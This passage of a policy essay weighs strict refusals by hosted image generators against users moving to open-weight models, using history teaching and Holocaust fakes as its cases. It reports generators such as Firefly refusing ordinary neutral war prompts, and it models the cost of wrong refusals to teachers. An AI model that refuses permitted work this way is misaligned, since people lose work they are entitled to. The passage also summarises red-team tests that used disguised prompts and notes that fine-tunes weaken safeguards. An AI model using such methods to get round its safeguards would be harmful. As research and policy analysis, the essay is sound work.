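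Third-party hosts can also add filters, as NightCafe did and as the terms of NVIDIA's hosted trial suggest. A history teacher or documentary maker who tries an open-weight model through a website may therefore find it as strict as the hosted generator they left.

### What happens when researchers ask for harmful pictures?

In *When Image Generation Goes Wrong*, Schneider and Hagendorff (2024) tested the five most downloaded Stable Diffusion models on Hugging Face and the five most downloaded on Civitai, as of June 2024. Their 50 prompts covered three categories of nudity and sex, five of violence, and one of compromising scenes with public figures. They ran each prompt 20 times per model, with a different random starting point each time.

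None of the models refused. On average, a commercial image classifier found nothing objectionable in 35.5% of the pictures, ranging from 18% for Epic Realism, a fine-tune from Civitai, to 55% for Stable Diffusion 3. The Hugging Face models generally produced fewer harmful pictures than the Civitai models.

An "unsafe" picture in this study could be what a history teacher wanted, since a violence classifier is likely to flag a convincing war scene. But only two of the 50 prompts dealt with war. The models' pictures of public figures were mostly unrecognisable or unrealistic, so they would have been poorly suited to a lesson on Stalin. The violent pictures also had a racial bias. About a quarter of the people in scenes of gang violence were Black, compared with about an eighth across all the pictures, although the prompts didn't mention race.

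The nearest recent equivalent is a test that Black Forest Labs commissioned from the firm Cinder before releasing its FLUX.2 models. Cinder used about 3,800 prompts, some direct and others disguised with indirect language or scrambled spelling, and people judged the results. Black Forest Labs reports that its five models had less than a tenth as many vulnerabilities as other popular open-weight models, including ones from Alibaba, ByteDance and Tencent, whose Hunyuan Image 3.0 did worst.

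The results call for some caution because the company chose the test and published them, but the gap is large. The test covered only child sexual abuse material and fake intimate pictures, and it couldn't directly measure what happens after someone adds a LoRA. No newer study seems to have tested the models of late 2026 on violence prompts like Schneider and Hagendorff's.

### Smartphones in the 1950s

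The University of Zurich study *Synthetic History* tested how the open-weight models Stable Diffusion XL, Stable Diffusion 3 and FLUX.1 schnell depict the past. The prompts combined 100 everyday activities with ten periods from the 17th century to the 21st, such as "a person listening to music in the 18th century". Each model generated ten images for every combination, for a total of 30,000.

To find anachronisms, the researchers had GPT-4o list modern objects that might wrongly appear in pictures for each prompt and write a yes-or-no question about each object. Three AI models that can read images then answered the questions, and the researchers used the majority answer. Stable Diffusion 3 did worst, with anachronisms in 20% of its pictures of the 19th century and 25% of those of the 1930s. Examples include a laptop in the 1930s and a smartphone in the 1950s.

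The percentages are approximate. When people checked a sample of the Stable Diffusion 3 pictures, they agreed with the automatic method 75% of the time. The method could also detect only the anachronisms on GPT-4o's list, so it would miss a coat ten years too modern. A teacher would notice a laptop and try again, but she might not notice the coat, and her pupils almost certainly wouldn't.

Many of the worst errors seemed to come from the activity in the prompt. Pictures of people listening to music tended to include modern audio equipment whatever date the prompt gave, presumably because the training pictures did. A teacher could reduce such errors by naming the objects she wants, such as a gramophone, instead of relying on the date.

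The models also defaulted to a particular visual style for each period. Between 73% and 79% of their pictures of the 1930s were monochrome, although the prompts didn't ask for that. For the 17th century they mostly produced paintings or engravings. When the researchers asked Stable Diffusion XL for photorealism and discouraged monochrome, its 1930s pictures shifted mainly to paintings. *Synthetic History* cites earlier work by Offert, who found it hard to get colour pictures of 1930s fascist parades that didn't look like early Kodachrome or colourised photographs. This is a practical problem for documentaries because a fake that looks like old film stock is easier to mistake for archive footage.

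### A war without casualties

In *Memory of the multitude and representation in AI-generated images of war*, Laba, Roman and Parmelee (2025) compared the open-weight model Stable Diffusion with two hosted models, Midjourney and Adobe Firefly. In August 2024 they sent the models 23 prompts about Russia's war against Ukraine and analysed the 200 resulting pictures. Some prompts were neutral, some took a Ukrainian or Russian point of view, and two asked for hypothetical works such as a film poster.

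Stable Diffusion generated images for every prompt. Firefly refused more than half, including six of the seven neutral ones, and often set the images it did generate in peaceful countryside. Midjourney refused five prompts about Vladimir Putin or Volodymyr Zelensky.

A user who switched from Firefly to Stable Diffusion would have got pictures, but not very informative ones. Stable Diffusion produced generic military scenes, often with unidentifiable flags or none. Across all three generators, soldiers appeared in 103 of the 156 pictures with people, while death, injury and suffering children were largely absent. Almost all the destruction shown was in cities, although much of the war has taken place in the countryside.

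Filters can't fully explain the missing casualties, because the model that refused no prompts also left them out. Its training images may be part of the reason. Laba and colleagues cite research that found wounded or dead people in only 1–2% of images on Russian and Ukrainian news sites. Their own prompts were also fairly mild, and Schneider and Hagendorff easily got violent images when they asked for them. An open-weight model will probably draw the dead if a teacher explicitly asks for them, but she has to know that they belong in the scene.

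The paper identifies its version of Stable Diffusion by a sampling method, DPM++ 2M Karras, which works with many models. Anyone repeating the test would need to know which model was used.

### Are hosted tools more accurate?

Architecture is a good test of accuracy because experts largely agree on what defines each style. In January 2025, Magrill, Gornstein and colleagues asked five hosted generators for four pictures of each of 30 styles and building elements (*Architecture inside the mirage*, 2026). Two architectural historians judged whether each picture was correct.

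Only 42% of the pictures were correct. Google's Imagen 3 did best with 52% and Microsoft's generator did worst with 32%, but the differences in overall accuracy weren't statistically significant. Common subjects averaged about two correct pictures out of four, and rare subjects averaged fewer than one.

The generators tended to add too much decoration. They drew ornate Corinthian capitals (the carved tops of columns) correctly 95% of the time, but the plainer Doric and Ionic ones only 5% of the time. A teacher who wanted the Parthenon, a Doric temple, could easily have got the wrong columns. The generators also confused medieval styles with their 19th-century revivals, which would matter in a lesson about either period.

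These results can't be compared directly with the anachronism rates for open-weight models, because a picture of a temple can be free of smartphones and still have the wrong columns. Magrill and colleagues also didn't test any downloaded models. They tested DALL-E 3, but OpenAI's current generator is Images 2.6, according to Mediasat's *OpenAI’s new Images 2.6 model can create animated GIFs* (2026). Newer models have probably improved somewhat, but there is no good evidence that either hosted or open-weight models are now reliable enough to use without checking, so switching from a hosted generator may not give a teacher more accurate images.

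### Would training on archive pictures help?

Fine-tuning a model on archive photographs would probably make its images more accurate for details that appear in the archive. Generators did worse on rare architectural subjects than on common ones, which suggests that they benefit from seeing more examples. A LoRA trained on several hundred photographs of one city in the 1930s should improve the shopfronts, trams and hats. The *Synthetic Memories* team trained its own models for this reason, but it hasn't published a measurement of how much more accurate they are.

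A good fine-tune also needs captions written by someone who knows the subject. If Doric and Ionic capitals are both labelled "Greek column", the model is unlikely to learn the difference. The model also picks up biases from the archive it is trained on. Many surviving photographs of Nazi Germany are propaganda, and perpetrators took many of those that show the persecution of Jews. A model trained on them could get the uniforms right while repeating the flattering camera angles. It would also have no evidence of what unphotographed events looked like.

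To measure the LoRA's benefit, historians could judge pictures the same model made with and without it, not knowing which were which. The prompts would cover scenes that aren't in the training photographs.

Training may not be necessary, because a teacher could supply a few archive photographs of the street with her prompt. Black Forest Labs says FLUX 3 Image Klein accepts up to ten reference pictures, and Qwen-Image 2.1 accepts the same number. Some hosted generators also accept uploaded pictures, so this is a weak reason to move to an open-weight model.

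### What the user leaves behind

The clearest loss with a downloaded model is a reliable mark of origin. When someone makes a picture through the FLUX.2 klein API, Black Forest Labs attaches signed metadata in the C2PA format, a standard for recording where a file came from. The signature makes tampering detectable, although a screenshot loses the record. The downloadable code includes an example of a pixel watermark and links to the C2PA standard, but users have to make sure their own software applies them.

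Which safeguards a teacher or film-maker loses by switching to an open-weight model depends on the service she leaves. Magrill and colleagues note that only a minority of image generators add watermarks or deepfake labels. The FLUX non-commercial licence requires users to disclose that a picture is AI-generated only where the law requires it. A film-maker can add her own caption and watermark, as the Archival Producers Alliance recommends. But a teacher may forget to label a generated street scene on a worksheet, and someone could later copy it from the school website and take it for a real photograph from 1938.

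Running a model locally also removes provider logs and abuse reporting. A hosting provider can detect and close an account that makes hundreds of fake atrocity photographs, and can change its system when a user reports a disturbing result. A teacher running a local model can report such a result to the developer, but the developer can't change the copy on her computer. Black Forest Labs acknowledges that it can't fully withdraw a model if someone discovers a vulnerability after release.

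She may also get sexualised pictures she didn't ask for. Common Sense Media found that Stable Diffusion easily sexualised women even when the prompt described them at work. That would be awkward in a demonstration to a class of 13-year-olds. The assessment is old, and the developers of newer models have worked hard on this problem, but a fine-tune can undo some of that work.

Model-sharing sites carry a further risk that users may come across sexual or hateful material, because the people who upload fine-tunes have many different interests. One of the ten popular models in the 2024 study was a version of Epic Realism called "Natural Sin". There is no count of how often someone looking for a 1930s photographic style would come across such material. Someone who downloads a base model directly from its developer has much less reason to browse these sites, so the risk falls mainly on users who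 want LoRAs.

### What the user gains

Open-weight models offer some projects a substantial privacy benefit. A team that turns survivors' testimony into pictures may have promised to keep names and details confidential, and with a local model the prompts and reference photographs can stay on its own computer. The team loses this benefit if it runs the model on somebody else's server. Black Forest Labs promotes its new model partly to organisations that need this kind of control over their data. A teacher who wants a picture of a shopping street benefits less, because the request contains little confidential information.

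Repeatability matters more to documentary makers. The sample code for FLUX.2 klein sets the picture size, the number of denoising steps (50), the guidance scale (4.0) and the seed, which determines the random noise the picture starts from. With the same model file, prompt, settings and software, the program should produce the same picture again, apart from small differences between graphics cards. A film-maker can see the effect of changing one word of the prompt, or recreate a scene months later if an editor or a lawyer asks for it.

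Making scenes match is harder with a service that keeps changing. Mediasat reports that OpenAI released Images 2.5 in September 2026 and had replaced it with version 2.6 by early November. A documentary with 60 matching scenes could easily take longer than that to make. With a downloaded model, the team can keep the same version until the film is finished and record its settings in the cue sheet.

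## Does displacement weaken the case for conservative refusals?

Displacement weakens the case for strict filters when malicious users switch to another tool, because they still do some of the same harm. When teachers and film-makers switch, the case usually gets slightly stronger because they recover part of what the refusal denied them, unless switching does more harm than the recovered picture does good. How much this matters depends on what strict filters prevent, and the most serious evidence on that concerns the Holocaust.

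### What invented pictures do to the record

In January 2026 a large group of memorial institutions, most of them German, published an open letter about AI-generated pictures of Nazi crimes. The first signatories included the memorials at Bergen-Belsen, Buchenwald and Dachau, and institutions in Austria and Belgium also signed. The letter, Gedenkstätten Hamburg's *Consistent Action Against AI-generated Holocaust Distortions on Social Media Platforms* (2026), describes invented scenes of prisoners meeting their liberators and of children crying behind barbed wire. It attributes such pictures to content farms seeking clicks and advertising money, and to people who want to blur the line between victims and perpetrators or promote revisionist history.

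CBS News' *As world marks International Holocaust Remembrance Day, concern over "AI slop" rewriting* (2026) reports that AI slop about the Holocaust first appeared in spring 2025 and that some sites were later posting it once a minute, according to Iris Groschek, a historian at the Hamburg memorials. One viral picture showed a little girl on a tricycle, whom the caption falsely identified as a 13-year-old from Berlin who died at Auschwitz. Jens-Christian Wagner, who directs the foundation responsible for the Buchenwald memorial, pointed to pictures of well-fed prisoners, which imply that conditions in the camps weren't so bad.

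The signatories also fear that people who see many fakes may start to doubt genuine documents. *AI and the Holocaust* (Makhortykh, 2024), a report for UNESCO and the World Jewish Congress, discusses a related danger called the liar's dividend. Once people know that AI can fake a photograph, a denier can dismiss a real one as AI-generated.

Neither document measures how far trust has fallen. Wagner has noticed the effects of Holocaust denial and trivialisation in some young visitors, but he links them particularly to rural areas where far-right thinking dominates, so the pictures may not be the main cause. A filter can do more to limit the number of fakes, but it can do little about the liar's dividend, because the existence of open-weight models is enough to make the denier's excuse plausible.

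### Who makes hateful pictures, and with which tools?

CyberWell's *AI-Generated Antisemitism* (2026), a report by a nonprofit that monitors social media, covers 307 antisemitic posts made with AI between January 2025 and February 2026. The posts include videos and songs as well as still pictures, and drew more than 30 million views in total. Posts about the Holocaust made up 21.5% of the sample, and most of these mocked it. Platforms eventually removed 63.5% of the posts, but many had already reached a large audience.

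A few people can do much of the damage. One Instagram account accounted for about 17 of the 307 posts and 18.6% of the views. One of its videos, a fake television news report denying the Holocaust, received 162,300 likes. By comparison, a teacher whose request is refused loses one picture for one lesson. This difference in harm is probably the best argument for accepting many wrong refusals to stop a few malicious users.

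The tools CyberWell names are all hosted, including OpenAI's Sora and Google's Veo for video, xAI's Grok, and Suno for music. This doesn't prove that most of the material comes from hosted tools, because CyberWell's analysts recognised AI content partly from platform labels and watermarks, which a picture made on a personal computer may not have. They also searched for antisemitic keywords and worked mostly with English posts, so the report can't show what share of all AI pictures of the Holocaust is hateful.

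Some of the people who posted hateful material added "for educational purposes" or a satire hashtag to it. People can do the same with prompts, so a provider can't simply trust a user who claims to be a teacher. That makes it harder to write an exception for education that only educators can use.

Filters on hosted models already miss a lot of hateful content. Ynetnews' *AI video generators easily create antisemitic, hateful content despite safeguards, study shows* reports on tests by the Anti-Defamation League, an American organisation that campaigns against antisemitism. Its analysts tried 50 prompts on four video generators and got antisemitic or extremist videos in at least 40% of the tests. Supporters of conservative refusals can reasonably conclude that filters need to be tighter, but the result also means that people who want hateful videos often don't need to switch to open-weight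 models.

### Does a provider answer for its own pictures?

A company that generates a fake camp photograph has helped to fake it, even if another tool could have done the same. Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024) note in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* that people usually expect closed models to meet product-safety standards, but that there are no settled norms for dividing responsibility between developers and users of open models. Makhortykh goes further, arguing that companies that design AI systems must take on the same kind of responsibilities as Holocaust historians and educators.

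Even well-meaning users can make harmful pictures. In 2023 an exhibition in the Israeli city of Ashkelon showed AI-generated images of Holocaust victims, and critics objected that the images modernised and beautified the victims. Makhortykh advises teachers to use "extreme caution" when making lesson materials about the Holocaust with generative AI. A refusal might sometimes keep such users from making a mistake.

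These are strong reasons for care, but none of the three documents includes a call for generators to refuse every picture of the Holocaust. The memorials want social media platforms to look for distorted history without waiting for complaints, let users report it as misinformation, label all AI content, work with experts and stop paying accounts that spread distorted history. The memorials accept in their letter that AI can be useful in teaching history. Rinke reports in *Alarm in Germany over AI Holocaust imagery* that Germany's culture minister supported labelling the images and removing them where necessary.

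CyberWell wants AI companies to define hate more clearly, test their models for coded antisemitism and disclose more about their safeguards. Makhortykh calls for guardrails that either limit fake evidence or tell users that AI made it. He also suggests that standards based on human rights law would focus on antisemitic and denialist claims and leave other Holocaust content alone, though he doubts this would be enough. He warns that correcting bias by favouring a few authoritative sources can narrow people's understanding of the Holocaust, a concern close to Richardson-Walden's about invisibility.

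The memorials, CyberWell and UNESCO's report make a strong case that fabricated pictures do harm, but a weaker case that broad refusals are the right remedy.

### Two kinds of displacement

Suppose a content farm and a teacher each ask a hosted generator for a picture of children behind barbed wire. The generator refuses both requests, and both users then install an open-weight model. Refusing the content farm prevented little or nothing, because it publishes its fake anyway. The refusal also set the teacher back less than if she had given up, since she still gets something close to the picture she wanted.

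The content farm's move to an open-weight model supports critics of strict filters. These critics often cite the teacher's move too, but it supports them only if it creates a new problem, such as an unlabelled picture that spreads beyond her classroom.

The following formula compares a strict filter with a looser one on the same hosted generator. *N* is the net benefit of the strict filter, so a positive number favours strictness:

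*N* = *M*·*a*·*h*·(1 − *s*·*k*) − *B*·*b*·[*v* − *t*·(*w* − *e*)]

The first half is the harm the strict filter prevents, and the second half is the burden it puts on people with good reasons for asking. All the values in the table are invented.

| Symbol | Meaning | Invented value |
|---|---|---|
| *M* | Malicious requests | 50 |
| *B* | Benign requests | 950 |
| *a* | Extra share of malicious requests that the strict filter refuses | 0.6 |
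| *b* | Extra share of benign requests that the strict filter refuses | 0.3 |
| *h* | Harm from one malicious picture | 10 |
| *s* | Share of the refused malicious requests that users take to another tool | Varies |
| *k* | Fraction of the harm that those users still do there | 0.8 |
| *v* | Value of one benign picture | 1 |
| *t* | Share of the refused benign requests that users take to another tool | Varies |
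| *w* | Value that those users recover there | 0.7 |
| *e* | New harm caused by their move | 0.2 |

Of the 1,000 requests, the strict filter refuses 30 malicious and 285 benign ones that the looser filter would have accepted. If nobody switches, the strict filter prevents 30 × 10 = 300 units of harm and benign users lose 285 × 1 = 285 units of value, for a net benefit of 15 units.

| Who switches | Harm prevented | Cost to benign users | *N* |
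|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 300 | 285 | +15 |
| Half of the malicious users | 180 | 285 | −105 |
| Half of the benign users | 300 | 213.75 | +86.25 |
| Half of both groups | 180 | 213.75 | −33.75 |
| Half of the benign users, with *e* = 1 | 300 | 327.75 | −27.75 |

In the second row, half of the malicious users switch and still do 80% of their harm, so 40% of the 300 units of harm still occurs. In this example, the strict filter stops being worthwhile once more than one in sixteen of the refused malicious requests moves elsewhere. That threshold is low because the strict filter was only slightly ahead before anyone switched. If each malicious picture did 30 units of harm instead of 10, the strict filter would still be ahead by 255 units with half of the malicious users switching.

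The harm figure is also the hardest to agree on, because it compares a viral fake about Auschwitz with a missing picture in a lesson, and people will weigh those very differently. One way round this is to work out how harmful a malicious picture has to be for the strict filter to break even. If nobody switches to an open-weight model, a malicious picture must do 9.5 times as much harm as a benign picture does good. That figure rises to about 15.8 if half of the malicious users switch and no benign users do, and falls to about 7.1 if half of the benign users switch and no malicious users do. Someone who thinks a Holocaust fake is a hundred times as bad as a missing lesson picture can still favour the strict filter in all three cases.

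### How many malicious users would move?

Some groups are probably much more likely than others to move to open-weight models when a filter refuses them. Someone who wants a hateful picture as a joke may give up or write something else. A content farm needs thousands of pictures, so the effort of setting up an open-weight model is soon worthwhile. Committed propagandists might also move, much as the organised uploaders did after Civitai's ban.

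Bellingcat's *The Folly of DALL-E* (2023) reports that people used Microsoft's hosted generator that year to make hateful pictures, although open models already existed. Convenience evidently matters to malicious users as well as to teachers, so filters may deter some of them. But people who stay with a hosted tool because it gives them what they want might switch to an open model after a week of refusals.

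Counting people would also understate the effect. If the most active malicious users are the most likely to move, a fifth of users could account for half of the harm that moves. *s* should therefore weight requests by the damage they would have done.

The fraction of harm that remains after malicious users switch tools, *k*, could be low if the new tool makes less convincing pictures or takes longer to use. It could also exceed 1, because pictures from a local model may lack a watermark, as noted earlier, and so be harder to trace. CyberWell found videos with the same Sora watermark on at least three TikTok accounts, and suggests that platforms could use such marks to find copies of a video they have already removed. If *k* were 1.25 and half of the malicious users moved, the strict filter in the example would prevent 112.5 units of harm instead of 180.

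### When does a teacher's move count against the filter?

When her request is refused, the teacher loses the full value of her picture. If she then switches, she gets *w* back but adds *e* to the damage, so switching reduces the total damage if *w* is greater than *e* and increases it if *w* is smaller. With the invented values, the damage is 1 if she doesn't switch and 1 − (0.7 − 0.2) = 0.5 if she does.

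A critic who counts a lost picture for every refused teacher, and then adds displacement as a separate harm, counts some of the damage twice, because a teacher who has moved to an open-weight model has regained most of what she lost. The critic can still object to the refusals themselves, whether or not open-weight models exist, because refusals cause a loss of 285 units in the first row of the table, where nobody has moved.

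The new harm can exceed the recovered value in two kinds of case. A teacher who chooses to switch presumably expects the picture to be worth her trouble. If she is right, *e* can be greater than *w* only because of harm to other people, such as strangers misled by her unlabelled picture. She may also be wrong because she misjudged the risk to herself and her pupils, for example by opening a model-sharing site in front of the class. The worst cases probably involve realistic scenes of atrocities.

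A documentary team that labels its pictures, keeps records and asks a lawyer to check them has a low *e*. A team that values privacy and repeatability may have a *w* close to *v*, or even above it, in which case displacement hardly harms it. A team that would have chosen an open-weight model anyway doesn't belong in *t*, because the refusal didn't cause the move.

Displacement also has a limited effect because few refused teachers seem to switch to open-weight models. Earlier evidence suggested that fewer than one in five do. If one in five switched, the strict filter's advantage in the example would grow from 15 to 43.5. Even if *e* rose to 1, their moves would take only 17.1 off the original 15, leaving a net loss of 2.1. Reducing wrong refusals would help teachers much more. A filter that wrongly refused 20% of benign requests instead of 30%, while stopping just as many malicious ones,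 would add 95 without any switching.

### Who bears the cost?

Benign users who don't switch, whether by choice or because they can't, lose the most. In the row where half of the benign users move, those who stay and those who move each have 142.5 refused requests. Those who stay lose 142.5 units and those who move lose 71.25, so two-thirds of the remaining loss falls on the half who stay.

The users who do not switch to open-weight models are likely to be classroom teachers, since well-equipped film and memory projects can switch more easily. Displacement can therefore make the average result of a strict filter look better without helping those teachers. A provider that judged its policy by the number of users who eventually got a picture would overlook this.

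The formula overstates the loss for people who don't switch. Many teachers who are refused will reword the prompt, use another hosted generator or find a photograph, and those who succeed don't lose the full value of the picture. If the average loss for people who don't switch were 0.4 instead of 1, the total loss would fall from 285 to 114, and the strict filter would be ahead by 186 if nobody switched. The loss is largest where no photograph exists and every large provider blocks the same subject.

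As the Ashkelon exhibition illustrates, some pictures that curators and teachers want may mislead viewers, and their true value could be close to zero or even negative. Anyone who agrees with Keck's objections to generated Holocaust images will put *v* much lower than a teacher who finds them useful. People who disagree about filters are therefore partly disagreeing about whether these pictures should exist, which migration figures can't settle.

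### When the filter can't tell the two apart

The example assumes that the filter refuses malicious requests twice as often as benign ones. This is doubtful for the scenes in the memorials' letter. A content farm and a teacher might both type "children behind barbed wire, 1944", and the prompt contains nothing hateful. They differ in how they use the picture, which the generator can't detect.

If the filter refuses the same share *r* of both groups, the formula becomes:

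*N* = *r*·{*M*·*h*·(1 − *s*·*k*) − *B*·[*v* − *t*·(*w* − *e*)]}

The expression in curly brackets doesn't depend on *r*, so the provider does best by refusing every such request if it is positive and accepting every one if it is negative. With the invented values and no switching, the expression is 500 − 950 = −450, so the provider should draw the children.

That result is sensitive to the mix of users. Blocking the whole subject becomes worthwhile once more than one request in eleven is malicious. If half of the malicious users would switch, the threshold rises to one in seven.

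For most historical subjects, such as trench warfare or a Roman siege, the share of malicious requests is probably well below either figure. Emotional scenes in concentration camps might be an exception. A site that posts a fake every minute publishes 1,440 a day, as many images as a large number of teachers would request. Social media posts don't measure requests to any one generator, so this is only a reason to suspect a high malicious share. It suggests that the case for caution is strongest for a few narrow subjects that content farms exploit heavily, and much weaker for violence, war or politics in general.

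Content farms are also among the users with the most to gain from switching, so displacement may most undermine a broad block on the same subjects that best justify one. By contrast, if platforms removed fakes sooner and stopped paying for them, *h* would fall whether the content farm used ChatGPT or a model on its own computer.

### Does a hosted picture add any risk?

Kapoor and colleagues argue that people should judge open models by their marginal risk, which means the harm they add beyond what closed models and older technology already make possible. Their framework has six steps. Applied to fake photographs of the Holocaust, it looks like this:

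1. Identify the threat. A content farm or a denier publishes an invented scene as a real photograph.
2. Estimate the risk without open models. Forgers could already use editing software or add a false caption to a real picture, and hosted generators will draw some of these scenes.
3. Describe the existing defences. Platforms remove some posts, and archives can check a picture against their records.
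4. Look for evidence that open models add to the risk, for example by producing more fakes or more convincing ones.
5. Ask how easily the defences could adapt, perhaps through better labels or faster removal.
6. State the uncertainties. CyberWell's data, for instance, can't show how many fakes came from open models.

Most research falls short at the fourth step. Kapoor and colleagues applied the framework to seven earlier studies of misuse and judged six of them incomplete. In their own preliminary analyses, they rated the marginal risk of using open models to find software flaws as low. They rated that of fake intimate pictures as considerable, because a model fine-tuned on a real person's pictures lets people without expertise make fakes that used to take skill. Fake atrocity photographs seem to fall somewhere between the two. A forger can often use a hosted tool or an old picture, but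 a LoRA that renders uniforms and insignia accurately would make the fake more persuasive.

Refusing to draw a picture can prevent harm even if a free model could make it, because some malicious users may not switch to that model and others may do less harm with it. Opponents of strict filters may argue that a hosted generator adds no risk by drawing a picture anyone could make elsewhere. The added risk is close to zero only if *s*·*k* is close to 1, where *s* is the share of malicious users who would switch and *k* is the share of the harm they would still do. If *s* is 0.5 and *k* is 0.8, *s*·*k* is 0.4, and the refusal still prevents 60% of the harm.

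The baseline can also change over time. If ten providers each decide that another permissive generator makes no difference because nine others exist, each may be nearly right, but together they remove every obstacle for someone who wouldn't have installed an open-weight model. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) notes that most evaluations still don't compare open models systematically with the alternatives. It adds that a comparison on the day of release isn't enough, because later fine-tuning can weaken a model's protections.

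Marginal risk is still the right idea for estimating what a refusal achieves. But Kapoor and colleagues say their framework isn't a complete guide to releasing models, because it doesn't weigh benefits against risks. A refusal policy needs that comparison too, so the formula includes the teacher's loss.

### "Someone else will do it"

The philosopher Jonathan Glover examined a version of this excuse in *It makes no difference whether or not I do it* (1975). A scientist might say that turning down a job in weapons research is pointless because someone else will take it. Glover took such arguments seriously, because a person who cares about consequences can't ignore that an outcome will be the same either way. But he distinguished cases in which somebody else really would do the whole harm from cases in which each person's share merely seems too small to matter.

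In Glover's second case, a hundred bandits raid a village where a hundred people are about to eat. If each bandit steals one person's lunch, he plainly harms that person. If instead each takes a single bean from every bowl, no one notices any one theft, but the villagers still go hungry. Glover concluded that small contributions to a harm count even when nobody can perceive them separately. The ten permissive providers are in much the same position as the bandits.

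A single provider facing determined propagandists is closer to the scientist. If its refusals only send them to another tool that works just as well, its strictness protects only its own conscience and reputation. Some people would say that this is enough, because a company shouldn't make propaganda even if it will be made anyway. Others would say that it doesn't justify refusing 285 honest requests. Complete displacement would therefore be decisive only for the second group.

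A provider that refuses too much can use the same excuse, that a disappointed historian can always turn to Stable Diffusion. If half of the benign users switch and recover 70% of the value, other tools restore only 35% of the value lost to refusals, before counting any new harm. A provider that doesn't accept "someone else will do it" as a reason to generate propaganda can't comfortably use it to justify refusing teachers.

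### Futile or perverse?

In *The Rhetoric of Reaction* (1991), the economist Albert Hirschman described recurring arguments against reform, including futility (the reform will change nothing) and perversity (it will bring about the opposite of what its supporters intended). The claim about displacement comes in both forms, as "They'll just use another model" (futility) and "you'll drive teachers to the worst tools" (perversity).

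Hirschman pointed out that the futility and perversity arguments are hard to reconcile, because a policy that has no effect can't also make things worse. Someone can consistently make both arguments about image filters only by applying them to different people, claiming that filters don't stop propagandists but do make things worse for teachers.

Each can then be stated in numbers. A filter is completely futile against malicious users when *s*·*k* equals 1 and perverse when *s*·*k* exceeds 1. If *k* is 1.25, more than 80% of them would have to move for the filter to be perverse. For benign users, displacement is perverse when *e* exceeds *w*. The evidence from other services doesn't come close to showing that 80% of blocked users move, although nobody in those studies was in quite the same position as a propagandist whose prompt was refused.

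An argument can fit a familiar pattern and still be right, and Hirschman accepted that reforms sometimes backfire. His work is more useful as a warning about how easily people assume that they must. Partial displacement is much less dramatic than either story, and the filter still does some good, with some drawbacks.

### Habits, demand and feedback

The formula treats each request separately, so it leaves out what users do after they switch to an open-weight model. A teacher who installs one to make a single picture that a hosted generator refused may go on using it for everything, including pictures the hosted generator would have made, such as a medieval market. Those later pictures might then lack a mark of origin.

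Suppose, again with invented numbers, that each later picture adds 0.02 to the harm of her move. After 20 such pictures, *e* has risen from 0.2 to 0.6, still below the 0.7 she recovered. After 40 it reaches 1, the value at which the total turned negative when half of the benign users switched. Habituation could therefore realistically push *e* above *w*, even though no single picture does much damage. This would take years for a teacher who makes two or three pictures a term. It would happen much sooner for a heavy user, who may also gain more from the tool and so have a higher *w*.

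Displaced historians could also add to the demand for models without safeguards. If enough of them want accurate Nazi insignia, hobbyists have more reason to make and improve LoRAs that draw them, and propagandists can download the same files. This would increase *k* in the formula. If half of both groups switched, raising *k* from 0.8 to 1 would lower *N* from −33.75 to −63.75.

The mechanism is plausible, but the effect is probably small. Game designers, novelists, wargamers and extremists want the same insignia, and they probably far outnumber refused teachers. A few skilled people can also make a LoRA even if nobody else wants one. Displacement would matter more if large institutions began to commission and publish such models.

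Losing careful users may do more damage to the hosted generators. A historian who notices the wrong helmet or an impossible flag can tell the provider, which needs such corrections to improve its pictures of the past. If she moves to an open model, her corrections may help no one, because developers of open models generally don't see users' feedback or usage records, as Kapoor and colleagues note. The provider would also lose her corrections if she gave up on generating the images, so this is a cost of refusing her and not only of displacement.

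Her departure can also make the filter look more accurate than it is. In the example, the strict filter's 315 extra refusals include only 30 malicious requests, so more than nine in ten are mistakes. Suppose the people who made the 285 benign requests stop asking, while the malicious users keep trying. The next year, the same filter's extra refusals include only the 30 malicious requests, and the provider's records show no mistakes among them.

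A provider could avoid this error by asking refused users what they wanted, or by having historians review a sample of refusals before those users stop using the service. Without such checks, complaints from teachers might fall either because the filter has improved or because the teachers have left.

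## What could keep historical users on safeguarded tools?

A hosted generator that refuses fewer legitimate requests gives teachers and film-makers less reason to leave. The provider could judge requests more carefully, trust some users more, offer a different kind of picture, or mark its pictures so that fakes are easier to trace. It could still refuse some requests, and direct those users to a real photograph instead.

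### Judging the whole request

A keyword filter blocks "Hitler" regardless of the rest of the prompt. A contextual filter checks the whole request, and often the finished picture, against a written policy. This is how OpenAI's rules can allow a swastika in an educational or neutral picture. OpenAI trained the safety model behind Images 2.5 to consider the intent behind a prompt as well as its content.

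Some evidence suggests that contextual filters can avoid wrongly refusing most ordinary requests. OpenAI found that GPT-4o's image generator refused 0.7% of permitted requests on prompts that reflected real-world use, compared with one in seven in its adversarial tests. History wasn't a separate category, so the rate for atrocity scenes could be much higher. In the OVERT tests, the system whose text filter used a language model also wrongly refused fewer requests and blocked more harmful ones than two of its rivals.

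Checking the picture also seems to work better than checking the prompt alone. In OpenAI's test of Images 2.0, 685 pictures broke the rules. The prompt check caught 77.2% of them, the picture check 87.3%, and the two together 96.1%. A provider could therefore let through more of the doubtful prompts and decide after seeing the picture. But OpenAI wrote all the test prompts to provoke violations, so the figures don't show how many acceptable pictures either check would block.

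The obvious way to abuse a contextual filter is to lie about the purpose. If adding "for a Year 9 lesson" to a prompt always gets it approved, the filter is just a keyword filter that approves requests instead of blocking them.

### Germany's exception for teaching and history

German law has dealt with a similar problem for decades. Section 86a of the Criminal Code bans the public use of symbols of unconstitutional organisations, including the swastika, with a penalty of up to three years in prison. The ban applies even to people who don't support the organisation. According to *Kennzeichen verfassungswidriger Organisationen* (2025), a briefing from the German parliament's research service, the law is meant to make the symbols taboo whatever the purpose of their use.

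The ban has two main exceptions. A written exception covers uses that serve civic education, resistance to unconstitutional movements, art, science, research, teaching, reporting on current events or history, or similar purposes. Courts also don't apply the ban when a picture obviously and unambiguously opposes the organisation.

The leading judgment on the second, BGH (2007), comes from Germany's Federal Court of Justice. A lower court had fined a man who sold anti-Nazi stickers, clothes and CDs to punks. The federal judges assessed each disputed item separately and accepted a smashed swastika under a boot and a stick figure throwing a swastika into a bin. They objected to a CD sleeve with Hitler and an unaltered swastika on the front, because the only clear hint of opposition was a song lyric on the back. They still acquitted the seller because nobody could prove he had realised that the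 sleeve's message was unclear.

Opposition has to be visible at first glance. A Bavarian court rejected a cartoon in which a soldier's reflection wore a swastika armband, partly because viewers had to think before they could see the opposition.

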